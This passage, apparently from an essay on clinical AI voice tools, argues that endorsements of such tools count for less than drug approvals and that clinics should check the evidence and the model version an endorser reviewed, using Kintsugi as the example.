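The worry about endorsements is therefore stronger for voice tools than for medicines, which regulators examine before doctors can prescribe them. For now, a recommendation should lead a clinic to examine a voice tool's evidence for itself. The clinic should also check which version the endorser examined, because even a well-founded endorsement of Kintsugi's first model would not cover the later model a clinic can download today.
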